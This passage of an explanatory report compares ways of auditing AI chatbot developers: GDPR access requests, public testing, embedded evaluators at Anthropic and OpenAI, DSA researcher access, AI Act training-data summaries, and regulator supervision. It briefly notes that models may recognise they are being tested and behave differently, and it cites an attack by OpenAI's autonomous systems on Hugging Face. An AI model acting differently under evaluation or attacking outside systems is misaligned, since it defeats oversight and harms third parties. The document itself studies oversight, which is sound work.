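| The purpose is not data protection | Which right the answer would help her use, such as objecting or correcting an error | The legal duty or company promise that the audit will test |
| The request is too broad | A numbered list of the most important items, with dates | A narrower version to send if the company asks for one |
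| The company cannot identify her | Account address, usernames and dates of use | Instructions to send the request while logged in |
| The search would be disproportionate | Page addresses, exact phrases and the dates of particular conversations | A follow-up question about which systems the company searched |
| The answer is a trade secret | A request for reasons instead of code, and for the company to submit disputed material to the authority | Separate codes for a full refusal and a partly withheld answer |
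| The download tool is enough | The items that the tool left out | A comparison of the download with Article 15 before anyone complains |

If the Commission's sentence on overly broad requests became law, asking for "all my personal data" would become riskier. Participants could instead name each category they want, using the list in the company's privacy policy.

A participant could add a short statement of purpose:

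> I have used this account since February. I want to know how you use my personal data and check whether that use is lawful, so I can decide whether to object or ask you to delete any of the data. I am also taking part in a university study and may share your answer with the researchers.

The statement has to be true for each person who sends it, and participants with test accounts need a different one. The statement shouldn't promise that the participant will never claim compensation, because she may later discover that the company harmed her.

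If the letters mention the study, a company may recognise the participants and answer them more carefully than it answers other users, which would ruin a study of how often companies comply. For that kind of study, the auditor should leave the research out of the letters, as C-307/22 allows, and rely on the dated protocol to prove the purpose of the requests if a company alleges abuse.

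## Comparing access requests with other outside checks on AI developers

A complaint about a poor answer to an access request can take years, and many questions about AI developers do not concern anyone's personal data. Outsiders can also check on a developer by testing its models through the public interface or accepting an invitation to work inside the company. EU law also provides for researcher access to platform data, published summaries of training data, and supervision by data protection authorities.

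### Testing through the public interface

Anyone with an account can send prompts to a model and study its replies. Outsiders have no general legal right to do this, so they depend on the company's terms of service, and the company can close their accounts. Amani and colleagues tested web searches by sending the same 1,000 prompts to models from four companies. Their test shows the main advantages of this method, since they needed no permission beyond ordinary access and other researchers can repeat it.

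A company will struggle to distinguish a modest number of realistic test prompts from normal use, but the model may still detect that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists models' awareness of being tested among the main limits of testing a finished model. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, has found in joint work with OpenAI that this awareness affects how models behave.

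The tester also chooses the prompts, so a test can show that a failure is possible but not how often users encounter it. Testers can examine only the models that the company has released.

### Evaluators invited into the company

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. The six work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls within them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company cannot simply publish the evidence, because some of it could help malicious actors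 and some is commercially sensitive.

Three weeks later, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that using AI in research caused most of the acceleration.

METR could compare Anthropic's public statements with its private report. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it said it was plausible that the speedup did exceed that factor. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97. An access request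 could not have uncovered any of this, because none of it is personal data.

However, readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. When a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions, the company declined to provide the missing material. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), a letter to the committee's chair, Anthropic's Pip White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

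Redactions can be lighter than this. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

OpenAI's version is more limited. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says these organisations will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

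Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw reasoning. They can also review selected safety tests and many transcripts of earlier training and test runs. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. It takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI declined, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

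Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), they can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complains in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

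Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but says it breaks Altman's promise. Both points are fair. The published terms at least show readers what the assessors could not examine, which a company's answer to an access request rarely does.

Another weakness is that the developer may pay its own evaluator. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator that depends on a developer for income has a reason to avoid offending it, even if the contract gives the evaluator full editorial control.

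### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, gives researchers a route to data from the largest services. These are the platforms and search engines that about 10% of the EU's population use each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The European Commission added ChatGPT, as a search engine, on 31 August 2026. Its extra duties start at the end of December (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*).

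Article 40 gives researchers two main ways to get data. Under Article 40(12), they apply to the company for data that is already public. Under Article 40(4), they can get non-public data if a national regulator approves the request. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises the conditions from a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. Applicants must work at academic institutions and have no commercial interest. They must study a systemic risk to the EU, such as a threat to minors or elections, show that they can't get the data elsewhere, and meet strict security standards. They don't have to be based in the EU. Ireland's regulator decides on requests for data from most platforms, because most have their EU base there.

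A company can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data, or if access would endanger security or trade secrets. Companies may also argue about what counts as data, which the DSA does not define. Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms use the lack of a definition to offer only aggregated, predefined datasets.

Article 40(4) could be very valuable for auditing a chatbot. Weller suggests that researchers could ask how platforms profile users and flag content, and researchers have also called for data on companies' experiments with new features. Chatbot exports lack much of this information. The data also need not come from volunteers, so researchers could avoid the bias that arises when people who donate their data differ from other users.

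Regulators had not approved any Article 40(4) requests by mid-September 2026, so this access is still mostly potential. The Commission has enforced access to public data at least once, fining the social network X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers. But ChatGPT conversations are not public, so that route does not cover them. The duties also apply to ChatGPT's search function, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that its 159.1 million search users account for only part of ChatGPT's use. OpenAI could therefore argue that the duties do not cover a conversation about loneliness that involved no web search.

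### Training-data summaries under the AI Act

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they trained on. The duty covers models released since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. In the Commission's template, they name the large public datasets they used and say whether they trained on their users' data. For scraped text, they list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content taken, though smaller companies can list fewer.

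Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, has published such a summary for its small language model SmolLM3. This was easy to do because the training datasets were already public. A developer that wants to protect its sources can describe licensed and private datasets much more vaguely.

A summary covers material that the right of access does not, such as novels and news articles that contain nothing about the requester. But it's too coarse to show whether a particular page was in the data. If a developer scraped five million domains, the summary would name only 500,000 of them, and a running club's website would probably not be included. Participants can still use the list to improve their access requests. Someone who finds her old forum's domain on it can ask about her own posts there, and the developer can't easily reply that it doesn't know whether it scraped the site.

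### Supervision by a data protection authority

*Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Data Protection Commission, 2026) describes how the Irish data protection authority supervised AI products between 2021 and 2025. Companies take part voluntarily, usually before they launch a product, so that the authority can influence its design and identify serious risks early. The authority keeps this supervision separate from complaints and formal inquiries.

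A supervisory authority can examine a company's plans, which a user cannot do through an access request. When the Irish authority obtained commitments from companies that had planned to train models on private messages, a user might have had nothing to request yet. But the public has to trust the authority's account, and a company that takes part voluntarily has some control over what it tells the authority. It loses that control in a formal inquiry, because Article 58 of the GDPR lets the authority order it to hand over information and give access to its premises.

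Auditors cannot join these discussions, though they can send the authority evidence that the company might not have volunteered.

### The checks compared

The table applies the same criteria to all six checks. Its row on Article 40 covers only non-public data.

| Check | Who grants access | Who can refuse or redact | What outsiders see | Can the company tell? | How to verify the answer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
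| Access request | The law, to anyone whose data the company holds | The company, but the requester can complain or sue | One person's data | It sees the request, but usually recorded the data beforehand | Test accounts, repeated requests, complaints | Free to send, but recruiting participants is expensive |
| Public testing | The company, through its terms | The company can close accounts | Replies from released models | Often not, though the model may notice | Others repeat the test | Usually low |
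| Invited evaluators | The company | The company | Internal models, tests and documents, within agreed limits | Yes | Evaluators examine the evidence, but readers may not be able to | High |
| Article 40 of the DSA | A national regulator | The regulator, after any objection from the company | Data relevant to a systemic risk | Yes | Other approved researchers could request the same data | Long applications and secure storage |
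| Training-data summary | The law, to everyone | The company can describe some sources vaguely | An outline of the training data | It publishes one text for all readers | The Commission can investigate, and website owners can check their logs for crawlers | Free to read |
| Supervision | The company agrees to take part | The company, until a formal inquiry begins | What the authority chooses to publish | Yes | The authority can order the company to produce evidence | Public money and the company's time |

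### What access requests add

Access requests provide records of real use. When the woman in Dublin talked to her chatbot last winter, neither she nor the company expected an auditor to read the conversation, and nothing in it would have led the model to respond as if it were being tested. Donated conversations therefore have an advantage over public tests and most work by invited evaluators, because both can influence the behaviour they are meant to measure. OpenAI's assessors will also see some records of earlier behaviour, but OpenAI agreed in advance which records they would see.

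An auditor who uses access requests also needs no invitation, which matters most when a company invites nobody.

A false answer can have legal consequences too. A company that breaches people's right of access risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and people it harms can claim damages. In the United Kingdom, it is a crime to conceal or destroy data to avoid giving it to someone entitled to it. By contrast, Transluce's published terms include no penalty for misleading its staff. The legal penalties are a weaker deterrent than they appear, because few cases end in fines and someone first has to discover that the answer was false.

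### What access requests cannot reach

Access requests do not help with the risks that worry many AI safety researchers most. The file a user receives cannot show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. It also does not contain the developer's safety tests, most of its training data, or records of how its staff use unreleased models.

Apollo Research argues that some of the worst failures may arise during internal use, long before a model's release. It cites an attack that OpenAI's autonomous systems made on Hugging Face in 2026, which it says arose too early in development for a final test to have caught. A Hugging Face user could ask OpenAI whether it obtained her data in the attack, but she would not learn why the model attacked or whether OpenAI's monitoring should have stopped it. Outsiders need either a regulator with the right powers or evaluators inside the company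 to find that out.

### Combining the checks

An auditor can use one check to make up for the weaknesses of another. Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot recommends seeing a doctor less often when someone mentions a serious symptom late in a long conversation.

Public testing comes first because it is cheap. Suppose an auditor writes 100 conversations in which the user mentions chest pain in the third message, and another 100 in which the user mentions it in the same words in the sixtieth. The chatbot recommends a doctor in 90 of the first group and 60 of the second. Since the symptom and its wording are the same, the length of the conversation is the likely cause of the difference. But real users may seldom mention chest pain so late in a conversation.

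**Donated conversations** can show whether a chatbot recommends a doctor less often when people mention serious symptoms late. In 500 donors' histories, the auditor finds 400 serious symptoms mentioned early and 100 mentioned late. The chatbot recommended a doctor after 85% of the early mentions and 62% of the late ones, a gap of 23 percentage points. The margin of error on that gap would be about 10 points if the mentions were independent, but it is wider because some donors mentioned several symptoms.

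The histories alone could mislead, since people might mention milder symptoms late in a conversation. The test makes that explanation less likely because it kept the symptom constant. If the gap appeared only in the test, the auditor's long conversations may have been unrealistic. If it appeared only in the histories, she should check whether the symptoms differed or whether the app behaves differently from the interface she tested.

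**Letters and complaints** are for seeking information the exports omit, such as whether a safety filter flagged the late messages and whether the company was experimenting on those users. Participants should ask for all flags and experiment groups in writing when they request their export, because the company may delete these records before the analysis is finished. Those who get no proper answer can complain to the authority. With the participants' consent, the auditor can also give the authority the full pattern as grounds for a wider inquiry.

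The authority can order the company to give each participant their own data. It may be less willing to investigate how well the filter works for everyone, which is only partly a data protection question. To examine that, the auditor could apply for data under Article 40(4) of the DSA, or send her findings to the European Commission, which can investigate ChatGPT under the same law. Both routes depend on how far the DSA covers conversations without a web search.

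Amani and colleagues have already combined public testing with donated conversations, though they started with the conversations. Complaints have also led to an order to supply missing data, but the order was against YouTube, not a chatbot developer, and took more than six years. As of early December 2026, no authority was known to have made a chatbot developer hand over filter flags or experiment groups, and no known study had combined public testing, donated conversations and complaints, although such a case or study may exist. An auditor should therefore plan to publish the test and the donated conversations without waiting for the complaint to be resolved.
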